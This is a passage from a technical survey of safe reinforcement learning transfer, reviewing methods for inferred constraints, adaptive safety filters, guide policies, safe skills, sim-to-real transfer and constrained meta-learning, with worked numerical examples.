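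There seems to be no published test of either suggestion. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on Qadri and colleagues' theorem, but with known dynamics that stay the same. In that setting, the tube is what a safety filter needs, because the filter has to intervene before failure becomes inevitable. On four simulated systems, a filter trained with the inferred constraint performed about as well as one trained with correct safety labels.

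Zhang and colleagues take an approach similar to restricting the features. When the form of the constraint is known, they search for the parameters that make the demonstrations optimal under their learned model of the dynamics. If the assumed form is a circle of unknown size in the plane, the recovered constraint cannot depend on speed, so it cannot be a tube like the car's. They also analyse how errors in the dynamics model affect the recovered constraint.

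### Preparing for the wrong dynamics

A learner can also keep the dynamics in the constraint but allow for errors in them. For inferred rewards, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bounded the learner's loss of performance in terms of the distance between its dynamics and the expert's. Xu and Liu's *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that the same mismatch can make an inferred constraint unreliable and lead to unsafe movements, then addresses the problem.

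Their algorithm trains the policy against an opponent, a second policy whose interference represents errors in the dynamics. For the car, an opponent could partly release the brakes. The algorithm then adjusts the constraint to make the resulting policies match the demonstrations. This is the only method based on robust optimisation among the 18 in Liu and colleagues' overview table.

A robust policy is more cautious than necessary when the dynamics are favourable. If a car's brakes could be weak or strong, a policy designed for the worst case starts braking at 20 m even when the brakes are strong. Knowing the current dynamics would allow the car to brake later in that case.

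### Filters that follow the dynamics

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a single neural network to represent a car's tubes for many road conditions. Its inputs include the track boundaries ahead and the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip. The designer specifies the failure set, in which the car's centre of gravity is off the track, and the network supplies the tube for the current grip. At each step, the filter checks 129 possible commands and picks the one closest to the driver's that the network rates as safe. If the network rates none as safe, a recovery policy takes over.

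In simulation, a filter given the correct friction coefficient kept the car on the track in every trial, for coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and on 11 tracks that were not in the training data. A network trained only for a coefficient of 0.92 failed in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6. Covering the whole range made the car only slightly slower, by at most 0.45 m/s on the new tracks, than networks trained for the exact coefficient.

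The same experiments show a limit of the braking example, in which a tube that is too large only wastes space. At a true coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 43% of trials when the filter assumed 0.20 too much grip, and in 40% when it assumed 0.20 too little. Sahin and colleagues explain that a filter that assumes low grip issues conservative commands, which can themselves take the car off the track. On a straight road, strong brakes can do anything that weak brakes can, but in a curve, a steering command chosen for a slippery surface could turn a car with better grip too far. On a slippery road, overestimating the grip was much worse than underestimating it. At a true coefficient of 0.72, the car failed in 73% of trials when the filter assumed 0.92 and in 17% when it assumed 0.52.

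The researchers also installed the filter in a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The driver never succeeded, including when the filter assumed coefficients between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface with a coefficient of 0.92. The researchers did not test the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation.

This filter must be given the friction coefficient. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that infers the dynamics from the last few steps. It stores many candidate models, for example with different winds and loads, and calculates how well each would have predicted the most recent movements. It keeps the models whose error is within a set tolerance of the lowest error, and allows only commands that are safe under all of them. The tolerance can range from zero, which keeps only the best-fitting model, to a value large enough to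 keep every model.

The car with unknown brakes shows why keeping several candidates can matter. While the car cruises, the weak-brake and strong-brake models predict its movements equally well. A filter that keeps both models starts braking at 20 m, and the first moments of braking show which one is right. If the filter keeps only one, it may keep the strong-brake model, and the mistake would then show up at 10 m.

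In the main simulation, a drone flew through five gates from 26 random starting points. The wind reversed without warning, and an unknown load raised the drone's mass by 30%. The new filter reached the goal without a collision in every run, even with a tolerance of zero. Three filters that continuously update an estimate of the disturbance succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. A robust filter never collided, but only because it sent the drone out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never brought it back. The comparison somewhat favours the new filter, because its candidate models included the load, while the three updating filters modelled only outside forces. In eight flights of a real drone past an obstacle, with a fan blowing the drone towards it, the new filter never violated the safety limit. The same filter with a fixed model violated the limit in six of eight flights.

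AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that their filter is safe if the models it keeps always include one that does not overestimate the real system's ability to stay safe, and if some command always satisfies all of them. For systems like the braking car, where a command changes the speed first and the position only later, the proof also assumes that a change of dynamics does not by itself make the current state unsafe. A car with strong brakes that is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s can still stop. If its brakes then lose half their force, it is inside the tube, and even a filter that detects the change immediately cannot prevent the crash. At that speed, the car would be safe only if it had already been keeping at least 20 m from the wall.

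## Guide policies and safe skills from controlled training

An agent that inherits only a constraint still has to learn how to move without violating it. Inheriting safe behaviour can save it much of that learning. For example, a robot could learn to cross a room without touching a vase in a simulator, where breaking vases does no harm, and then use the same policy in a real room. The designer may not know what the robot will have to do there, so Yang and colleagues train the policy without a task. They then use this policy, the guide, to protect and teach a second policy, the student, as it learns the target task.

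### Training a guide without a task

In the source task, the guide receives the cost signal but no task reward, so it could meet the constraint by standing still. A student would learn little from such a guide, so Yang and colleagues reward the guide for the distance it covers in each step and for varying its actions, while a Lagrangian algorithm keeps its expected cost within the limit. A guide rewarded only for varied actions was also safe, but it explored less of the area, and its student needed more training to find a good policy.

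Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task if the actions are the same, the target's cost limit is no lower, and the new environment preserves the safety-relevant dynamics. They define the last condition using a function that maps target states to source states, dropping information the guide never had, such as the position of the goal. If two target states map to the same source state, every policy must have the same expected future cost in both. The function can therefore drop the position of the door but not a glass lamp, because the guide would then act the same way whether or not the lamp was in its path.

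### When the guide takes over

The proof covers a guide that acts alone, but the student has to act too. The student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good when only the guide acted, and it exceeded the cost limit early in training when only the student acted.

In the version that worked best, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over at the first unsafe step and stays in control until the episode ends. "Safe" in this work means that the average cost per episode stays within a limit. Suppose the robot may bump into furniture five times per crossing on average. If the student bumps into something once and the guide adds two more bumps on average, the expected total is three, which is within the limit. Under a hard limit, such as never breaking the vase, the guide would take over too late, because the vase would already be broken.

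The student also learns to imitate the guide for as long as it is unsafe. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, it maximises the total of

$$r_{\text{target}}-\lambda\,c+\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the student takes an action 80% of the time and the guide would take it 40% of the time, the logarithm is about −0.7. With a multiplier of 10, the student loses 7 points for that action, and with a multiplier near zero it loses almost nothing. The multiplier falls when the student's cost is below the limit, so a safe student is free to depart from the guide. Under a hard limit it never falls, so the pull towards the guide would never weaken.

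Yang and colleagues tested the method on three Safety Gym navigation tasks. Two algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early in training, and neither became safe on the hardest task, where eight hazards, a vase and the goal changed position in every episode. The student and guide together stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. A variant that gradually reduced the guide's share of control exceeded it on the two harder tasks.

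Only one other method was safe throughout, and it relied on an expert that had already learned the target task. The guided student soon earned about as much reward as that method. It could also eventually act safely on its own, while the other method's student still needed its expert to stay safe. The comparison leaves out the guide's own training, which matters less if one guide is reused for many tasks.

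### Guides for unknown dynamics

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the condition that the safety-relevant dynamics stay the same. They assume only that the target's dynamics belong to a bounded set, which the designer does not know while training the guide. They prove that, for some distance $\delta$, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the source dynamics is also safe under every dynamics in the set.

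The proof makes $\delta$ large enough to include the whole set, without specifying how large $\delta$ must be. It also doesn't show that a safe policy exists over such a range. For example, if the floor might be extremely slippery, perhaps only a robot that stands still is safe.

To prepare the guide for a wider range, Zubia and colleagues disturb its actions during training. They mix in random noise or the actions of an opponent that tries to raise the cost, or they reward the guide for behaving more randomly. A robot that has practised with unreliable motors may also cope better with a heavier body or less grip. The link between the amount of disturbance and $\delta$ is proven only in special cases, so they measured the effect in simulation. They used 64 combinations of eight masses and eight friction levels, each between half and one and a half times its source value. The table gives the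 expected cost for guides trained with random noise, first for the worst combination and then on average.

| Noise in training | One fixed hazard | Five hazards in varying places | Eight hazards and eight vases in varying places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 / 317 | 863 / 269 | 537 / 89 |
| 0.12 | 874 / 438 | 843 / 179 | 90 / 34 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91 / 22 | 286 / 127 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 96 / 18 | 859 / 168 |
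| 0.35 | 135 / 12 | 272 / 59 | 834 / 190 |

The cost limits were 5, 8 and 25. In the simplest environment, two guides stayed within the limit under all 64 combinations. In the other two environments, no guide met the limit even on average, regardless of the kind of disturbance it had trained with. More noise did not consistently help, and in the third environment the noisiest guides were worse than the one without noise. Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between noise levels, because the results come from a single batch of guides.

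A guide that is robust when acting alone can still protect a student poorly. The researchers compared the cost of a student's first round of training with that of learning from scratch under the same dynamics. For students with random policies, 39 of 42 guides lowered this cost on average over the dynamics. Under its worst dynamics, every guide raised the cost, by 19% to 264%. The guide from the simplest environment with a noise level of 0.29 incurred almost no cost when acting alone but raised its student's cost by 195% in the worst case.

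This may be because the guide takes over when the robot is already inside a hazard, where a careful guide has rarely been. If the robot stands still there, the cost grows with every step. The method did better with students whose policies were deterministic apart from added noise. For these students, 40 of the 42 guides reduced the cost even in the worst case.

Zubia and colleagues also followed two students through full training in the five-hazard environment, with the robot's mass increased by 50% and friction halved. The student with a noise-trained guide was safe almost from the start and earned more reward early on than the student with an ordinary guide. This result is encouraging but covers only one pair of guides under one set of dynamics.

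### From the simulator to the real system

If the designer already knows the target task's reward, the agent can learn the whole task in a simulator and needs no separate guide. A common precaution is to vary the simulator's physics during training and keep the average cost within the limit. However, a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it under some conditions. Suppose a policy never breaks the vase on grippy floors but breaks it on 20% of crossings on slippery ones. If half of the simulated floors are slippery, the average cost is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1, but the cost on a real slippery floor is 0.2.

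As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a cost wherever the varied simulators disagree about what happens next:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,v(s,a).$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the predicted next states and $\kappa$ sets the degree of pessimism. Braking hard next to the vase now adds cost even if the robot doesn't hit it, because the robot stops in a different place on each floor. As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit with this extra cost also meets it in reality, provided the extra cost is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Disagreement between simulators only approximates those errors. If every simulator has the same error, their predictions match and the extra cost is zero. The method met the constraints on two real robots without any training on them. However, the agent may avoid places that are safe but hard to simulate.

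Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, offer a guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the simulator. They start with a policy that already works safely in the real environment and train a replacement in simulation. The old policy keeps acting while they estimate the replacement's cost from its records:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big)c_t\Big].$$

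Suppose the old policy takes the straight path on 10% of crossings and the new one would take it on 40%. Each recorded straight crossing then counts four times. If 2% of the recorded crossings broke a vase, all on the straight path, the estimated breakage rate for the new policy is 8%. The new policy may act only once the upper confidence bound, not just the estimate, is within the limit.

The designer can repeat this for any number of replacements. The method gives each replacement a smaller share of the total permitted probability of error (a half, then a sixth, then a twelfth), so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within that fixed total. A poor simulator only increases the amount of real data the test needs.

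Unlike a student under a guide, the new policy does not act in the real environment until it has passed the safety test. But the test relies on the old policy's records, so it can only evaluate actions that the old policy sometimes takes. The proof also assumes a known upper bound on the weights. If the true weights exceed this bound, the method clips them and underestimates the cost, so an unsafe policy could pass.

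Both methods fix a policy's level of caution before it acts. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) presents a framework in which the deployed policy adapts to its surroundings and its level of risk can still be adjusted.

### Skills without the unsafe actions

A guide is a complete policy that the student eventually replaces, whereas skills are smaller pieces of behaviour that the agent keeps. A model learns the skills from earlier data, and in each new task a high-level policy learns only which skill to use when. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that training the model only on safe examples is not enough to make every skill safe. The training data then contains no unsafe actions, and generative models often assign high probability to data unlike what they were trained on.

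Their own model learns from both kinds of example. Leaving out a regularising term, it maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,x)-\mu\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,x)\big],$$

which makes safe actions likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The weight $\mu$ balances the two aims. The context $x$ is a summary of the last few states and can include, for example, an object that has just left the camera's view.

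A skill in SAFER is a code that a decoder turns into one motor command, given the state and the context. Codes near zero decode to likely actions, so the designer can exclude most unsafe actions by allowing only codes in a range around zero. Slack and colleagues prove that some range produces only safe actions, assuming that a safe action always exists and that training finds the best possible model. In practice they chose a range in which up to 15% of actions could be unsafe, because a narrower one might exclude too much useful behaviour.

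SAFER was tested on simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. The data came from a set of 40 such tasks, and the tests used six of the harder ones. It is unclear whether the model had already seen data from those six. SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on all six, with 7 to 1,707 violations in 50,000 steps and success rates from 21% to 89%. No other method succeeded more than 34% of the time. PARROT, an earlier skill method that doesn't use negative examples, caused more violations than learning from scratch on three of the six tasks. On one of those three, it caused 6,332 violations, compared with 2,045 from scratch.

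In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) use skills that each last ten steps. They train a separate predictor of the risk that a skill will cause a violation in the current state, instead of removing unsafe skills from the model. Before each choice, the program draws 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats this six times.

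On four simulated robots, the method earned more reward with fewer violations than Recovery RL, though on the humanoid robot the ratio of reward to violations was almost the same for both. The experiments did not include transfer to a separate new task. Longer skills also have a safety drawback because the robot carries out all ten commands before it chooses again, so it cannot react if the vase starts to topple during the second command.

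Both methods need recorded failures. Two alternatives build safety into the search for skills. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a real robot discovers its own skills, each of which must satisfy a user-supplied safety cost. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses human feedback and lets the designer choose how much variety to give up for closer agreement with that feedback.

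### Carrying behaviour or carrying a constraint

Yang and colleagues also continued training pre-trained policies on the target task without a guide. This did not make learning safer and sometimes made it worse. They suspect that an agent trained on one reward has difficulty adapting to another. The effect was clearest when the agent also kept its old estimates of future reward. Their student avoids this problem because it starts from scratch and only draws on the guide.

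A safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues interferes less with the new policy, since it rules out some actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. The method of Feng and colleagues falls in between, because it reuses old policies but evaluates them against a constraint separate from the task's goal.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two approaches and shows that a learned penalty can also encode old habits. Lin and Brown simulate users who pursue different goals, such as running at different speeds, but all dislike the same unsafe behaviour. Each user judges which of two recorded runs is better. One could learn a single reward from these judgements and add it to the new task's reward. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills that reflect the different users' preferences, freeze them, and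 train a high-level policy to combine them using only the new task's reward.

The table gives normalized averages over six simulated environments. A reward of 1 equals that of a method that knows the true safety signal, and a cost of 1 equals that of an agent that ignores safety.

| What the agent uses besides the task reward | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| The true safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
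| A reward learned from judgements about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| A reward learned from mixed judgements, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from mixed judgements (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Skills did better than the learned reward when the judgements mixed safety with the users' own goals. When one user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured that user's goal and its results worsened by at least 0.1, while the skills' results changed by less than 0.02. But a reward learned from judgements about safety alone did better than the skills. This suggests that transferring a penalty or constraint is better if the designer can separate safety from the old goals, and that skills are useful when the two are mixed. The target tasks included some of the users' own goals, so the experiment only partly tested transfer to new ones.

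Skills that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A robot with one skill for passing the vase on the left and another for passing it on the right could hit the vase if it switches between them halfway. Lin and Brown prove that combinations are safe if every skill is optimal, meaning it acts well from any state, not only along its usual route. Their bound on violations grows as the skills get further from optimal. They therefore penalise the high-level policy for choosing codes unlike those of known skills. A stronger penalty made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

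The same trade-off appeared in a small test modelled on language-model training, in which an agent chose between two responses to a query. An agent trained only on the task reward scored 0.95 but had a cost of 0.24 from harmful choices. An agent that used skills had zero cost but a reward of 0.75. Some of the lost reward was unavoidable, because the task reward sometimes favoured the harmful response.

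The rest of such a loss can come from actions that no skill includes. If all the robot's skills pass the vase on the left, it may never reach a window on the right, even if the route there is safe. A correct constraint would permit that route, but the robot would have to learn it by practice.

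## Meta-learning for adaptation under constraints

Meta-learning aims to train an agent on many source tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data, which gives it fewer chances to do harm while practicing. An inner loop starts from shared parameters and adapts them to one task. An outer loop measures how well the adapted versions perform and updates the shared parameters so that later adaptations work better.

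In the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the inner loop is one or a few steps of gradient descent:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_i\Big[L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared parameters, $L_i$ is the loss in task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop minimizes only the loss after the step, so the best starting point can be one that does poorly in every task, if a single step from it is enough to do well.

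Choosing a starting point only for how well the agent performs after adaptation can violate constraints, because the agent's first actions in the new task come from that starting point. Suppose a robot can adjust only the clearance it keeps from a vase. It needs 10 cm on carpet and 40 cm on a polished floor, a smaller clearance earns more reward, and each update changes the clearance by at most 5 cm. If only the final clearance matters, the best start is 25 cm, since three updates then reach the right value on either floor. But on the polished floor, the robot is too close to the vase at the start and after each of the first two updates. Starting at 40 cm keeps the robot safe on both floors, but it then needs six updates on carpet. Safe meta-learning methods differ mainly in whether they require the starting policy, the intermediate policies or only the final policy to be safe.

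### Differentiating through a safe update

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, aim at safety after adaptation. Their inner loop consists of CPO updates, each of which solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\phi}\; g^{\top}(\phi-\phi_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\phi-\phi_k)^{\top}H(\phi-\phi_k)\le\delta,\quad b+a^{\top}(\phi-\phi_k)\le 0.$$

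The vectors $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $b$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the cost limit. The condition with $H$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. If no policy within that distance meets the limit, the update reduces cost without regard to reward.

The outer loop's update depends on how the solution changes with the starting point. Because the problem is convex, its solution satisfies a known set of equations, which Cho and Sun differentiate to calculate this change. The outer loop then takes its own CPO step, which raises the average reward of the adapted policies while keeping their average cost within the limit.

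They argue that with small enough steps, the starting point never gets worse in reward or cost during training. This guarantee does not bound the cost in a new task. Their differentiation software could also handle only small networks (two layers of 32 and 16 units), and because of it they had to replace $H$ with Euclidean distance. They acknowledge that this replacement can compromise the guarantee.

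The experiments were more demanding than the theory. In one of three Safety Gym environments, a car had to drive in a circle among 3 to 7 hazards during training and 7 to 12 during testing, when the cost limit also dropped from 10 to 5. The meta-trained agent adapted to the lower limit. CPO without meta-learning was unstable in testing, and the algorithms that ignore cost exceeded the limit. Each result comes from three training runs.

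### Fewer violations when tasks are similar

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that meets $T$ tasks one after another and practises for $M$ steps in each. Within a task it uses CRPO, an algorithm that improves reward while the constraints hold and otherwise works on reducing a violated one. If CRPO knows the exact values of actions, the final policy's reward shortfall and its constraint violation are both at most

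$$\frac{2}{\alpha M}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)+\alpha K,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy for the task, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $K$ a constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as $\pi_0$ gives less probability to the actions that $\pi^*$ takes.

A good starting policy is therefore one that is close to the best policies of many tasks. After each task, the outer loop moves $\pi_0$ towards the policy the agent has just learned, and it adjusts the learning rate too. In an idealised setting where the agent finds out the best policy after each task, the average shortfall and the average violation are of the order of

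$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^2},\qquad D^2=\min_{\phi}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\phi).$$

$D$ measures how much the tasks differ. If the best policy passes the vase on the left in every task, $D$ is zero, and the bound approaches zero as tasks accumulate. If it passes on the left in 90% of tasks and on the right in the others, $D^2$ is about 0.33 at that decision, and with an even split $D^2$ is 0.69. Adding tasks does not reduce the part of the bound that depends on $D$, but four times as much practice in each task halves it.

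In practice, the agent has only the imperfect policies it has learned and must estimate how often they visit each state. The term $\log T/T$ then becomes $1/\sqrt T$ plus the average estimation error.

The guarantee suits soft constraints. It covers only the final policy in each task, not the practice before it. It is also an average, so a mean excess of 0.5 over 100 tasks could come from a single task that exceeds its limit by 50. The starting policy must also give every action some minimum probability, including unsafe ones such as driving into the vase.

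Khattar and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes whose positions change between tasks, and on several simulated robots. On Frozen Lake and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, it reached higher reward and lower constraint violations sooner than other ways of choosing a starting policy. On Acrobot, a policy trained on one other task earned high reward but violated both constraints. Averaging the policies from earlier tasks worked badly even when the tasks were similar.

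### Safety at every step

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require that the starting policy also meet the cost limit in every task of the training family. The outer loop still maximises the reward after adaptation, but in the clearance example the added constraint rules out 25 cm and leads to 40 cm.

An adaptation step then reweights the actions of the starting policy:

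$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ are advantages, the extra reward and extra cost that an action brings compared with the policy's average. $u$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $\eta$ limits the step size. Suppose the robot initially takes the straight path (10 points, and a broken vase one time in five) and the detour (8 points, no breakage) equally often. The straight path then has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.1, while the detour has advantages of −1 and −0.1. With $\eta=1$ and $u=0$, the straight path's share rises to 88%, and the expected cost of 0.18 exceeds the limit of 0.1. With $u=10$, the reward and cost terms cancel, so the robot keeps the even split and its expected cost equals the limit.

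Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy is safe in the new task and the step is small enough, the new policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The new policy can then start the next step, so every policy along the way is safe. Requiring strict safety gives up some reward, and in that case they compare the adapted policy only with the best policy that stays a certain distance inside the limit. To compare it with the true optimum, they have to let the starting policy exceed the limit slightly.

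The formula also saves computation because it avoids solving and differentiating an optimisation problem at each step. Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing, with strict compliance with the constraints, on benchmarks that included walking robots and collision avoidance. Their plots show the highest cost over all test tasks, a stricter measure than the average.

However, the formula depends on the new task's advantages, which an agent does not know when it starts the task. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out that this guarantee assumes a known test task, and they try to remove that assumption.

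### A fallback policy and a list of candidates

Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm first draws many tasks in a simulator. It keeps enough of them that a new task will probably be within $\varepsilon$ of one it kept, where distance means the largest difference in rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities. For each kept task, it computes a near-optimal policy and records its expected reward and cost. It also computes a single fallback policy that is safe, with some margin, in all the kept tasks.

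In the target task, the agent selects the candidate with the highest recorded reward but begins by running only the fallback policy. Later, it chooses between the two at random at the start of each episode, picking the candidate with probability $\alpha$. If the observed averages differ from the recorded values by more than chance and training error can explain, the agent drops the candidate and tries the next one. If they match for long enough, it raises $\alpha$.

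Suppose the discount is 0.9, the cost per step is at most 1, and the fallback policy's expected cost is 1 unit below the limit. The first increase then raises $\alpha$ to about 5%. At that share, even the worst candidate could not push the expected cost over the limit. If the training errors are negligible, $\alpha$ reaches about 28% after six increases and 74% after eleven.

With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit and the final mixture is near-optimal. The amount of practice the agent needs depends on how many tasks it takes to cover the distribution, not on the number of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can manage with substantially less practice in the worst case. The training phase greatly reduces this practice if most tasks are alike. But if $d$ properties of the environment vary evenly over a range, the number of tasks needed to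 cover the distribution grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, and the training phase helps little.

With the same discount and margin, the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 1/1538, so the new task's transition probabilities must be within a tenth of a percentage point of those of a listed task. For a run of a million episodes and an error parameter of 0.01, the rule for raising $\alpha$ requires about 63,000 episodes before the first increase.

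The required margin also excludes hard constraints, because no policy can stay below a limit of zero if costs cannot be negative. Mixing would be the wrong approach there anyway, since a candidate that always breaks the vase would break it in 5% of episodes.

The experiment's tasks were versions of a 7-by-7 grid that differed only in how often a random move replaced the chosen one. This noise level was usually around 0.3, and the fallback policy was the best policy for the maximum, 0.5. The best route is a short one between unsafe cells when noise is low, and a longer one along the edge when it is higher. Over ten test tasks, the new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. All the methods stayed within the limit, but they all started from the same fallback policy, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast they learn than of how safe they are.

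### Uncertainty about the task as part of the state

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, criticise the use of expected total cost in earlier methods, because it allows violations in particular states. They also argue that a search over policy parameters represents the agent's uncertainty about its task only indirectly. Their own method puts the uncertainty into the state. Besides the physical state $x$, the agent keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible task given everything observed so far. The highest achievable probability of never entering an unsafe state is then

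$$V(x,b)=g(x)\,\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V(x',b').$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, $o$ is the agent's next observation, $x'$ is the next physical state, and $b'$ is the belief updated by Bayes' rule.

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall and needs 10 m to stop with strong brakes or 20 m with weak ones. At 15 m from the wall, $V$ is 0.9 with a 90% belief in strong brakes and 0.5 with a 50% belief, although the car's position and speed are the same. At 25 m, $V$ is 1 under either belief, because a brief touch of the brakes shows which kind they are while there is still room to stop. The equation accounts for the value of such a test automatically.

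Li and colleagues discount the future during training. One minus their discounted value has the same form as the score of Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, except that it also takes the belief as an input. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted equation has a unique solution and that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true probability of staying safe as the discount factor approaches 1.

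These proofs use exact beliefs, which require too much computation in complex tasks. The practical algorithm replaces the belief with a neural network's summary of the agent's history. One policy proposes actions to earn reward, and a safety policy takes over when the critic's score is too low. During adaptation, the summary changes but all network weights stay fixed.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Each task had a different target speed between 0 and 3, with a speed limit of 1.5. After training on 100 tasks, the algorithm had almost no violations on 30 new ones and still earned competitive reward. A Lagrangian version of a standard meta-learning algorithm had fewer violations than the unmodified algorithm but did not come close to zero. Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu because they could not get them to work well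 with the same amount of data.

The tasks in this test differed only in reward. The robot's body and the speed limit stayed the same, so whether an action was safe did not depend on the task. The results show that the method can balance reward against a known limit, but the test does not examine the method's main idea, that the same physical state can be safe under one belief and unsafe under another.

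### Adapting a safety critic from recorded data

The designs above all adapt a policy to the new task's reward. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) had earlier used meta-learning to adapt only the knowledge of risk, which can then protect an agent in any task with the same definition of failure. It extends Recovery RL, which pairs a safety critic with a recovery policy.

The method has three phases. The first uses MAML to train a safety critic on recordings from several environments with different dynamics, so that a few gradient steps are enough to adapt it to another environment. The second takes those steps on a small recording from the target environment and trains the recovery policy. In the third, the agent learns its task in the target environment while the critic and recovery policy protect it and continue to adapt. The agent never has to practise in the source environments, so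 their data could come from old accident logs.

The most informative comparison is with a critic trained on all the same recordings at once and then adjusted to the target, without an outer loop to prepare it for adjustment. In two simple navigation environments, this critic did nearly as well as MESA. Luo and colleagues suggest that which actions were safe there hardly depended on the dynamics. The difference was larger for two walking robots, each with one joint that had lost power, because a single critic could not represent the border between safe and unsafe for every version of the body. Across the new environments, MESA reduced violations by up to half.

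These counts leave out the violations in the small recording from the target environment:

| Environment | Recorded steps in the target | Of these, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 200 | 36 |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 11,200 |

On HalfCheetah, a quarter of the recording was enough, but with an eighth the critic became noticeably worse. With meta-learning, the agent thus needed fewer failures in the target environment, but it still needed some. Someone has to collect those failures in a way that does little harm, for example at low speed.

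### A prior over constraints

Demonstrations can replace recorded failures. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, infer both the reward and the constraint of a new task from a few demonstrations. Their training tasks share dynamics, but each has its own reward, cost function and cost limit. Kim and colleagues instead assume one constraint for all tasks.

The inner loop adapts shared reward parameters with one gradient step, as in MAML. For the cost function it solves

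$$\eta_i=\arg\min_{\eta}\; G_i(\eta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\eta-\omega\rVert^2,$$

where $G_i$ measures how poorly a cost function with parameters $\eta$ fits the demonstrations of task $i$. The other term pulls the result towards the shared parameters $\omega$, which act as a prior. The outer loop checks how probable the adapted reward and cost make further demonstrations of the same task, and improves both sets of shared parameters. The training tasks therefore need plenty of demonstrations, and only the new task can manage with few.

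Suppose the new demonstrations alone give a clearance of 50 cm and the prior gives 30 cm. If the two terms are equally strong, the estimate is 40 cm. Since $G_i$ is an average over demonstrations, a fixed $\lambda$ gives the prior the same weight after 500 demonstrations as after five. A designer who wants the data to eventually outweigh the prior has to lower $\lambda$ as demonstrations accumulate.

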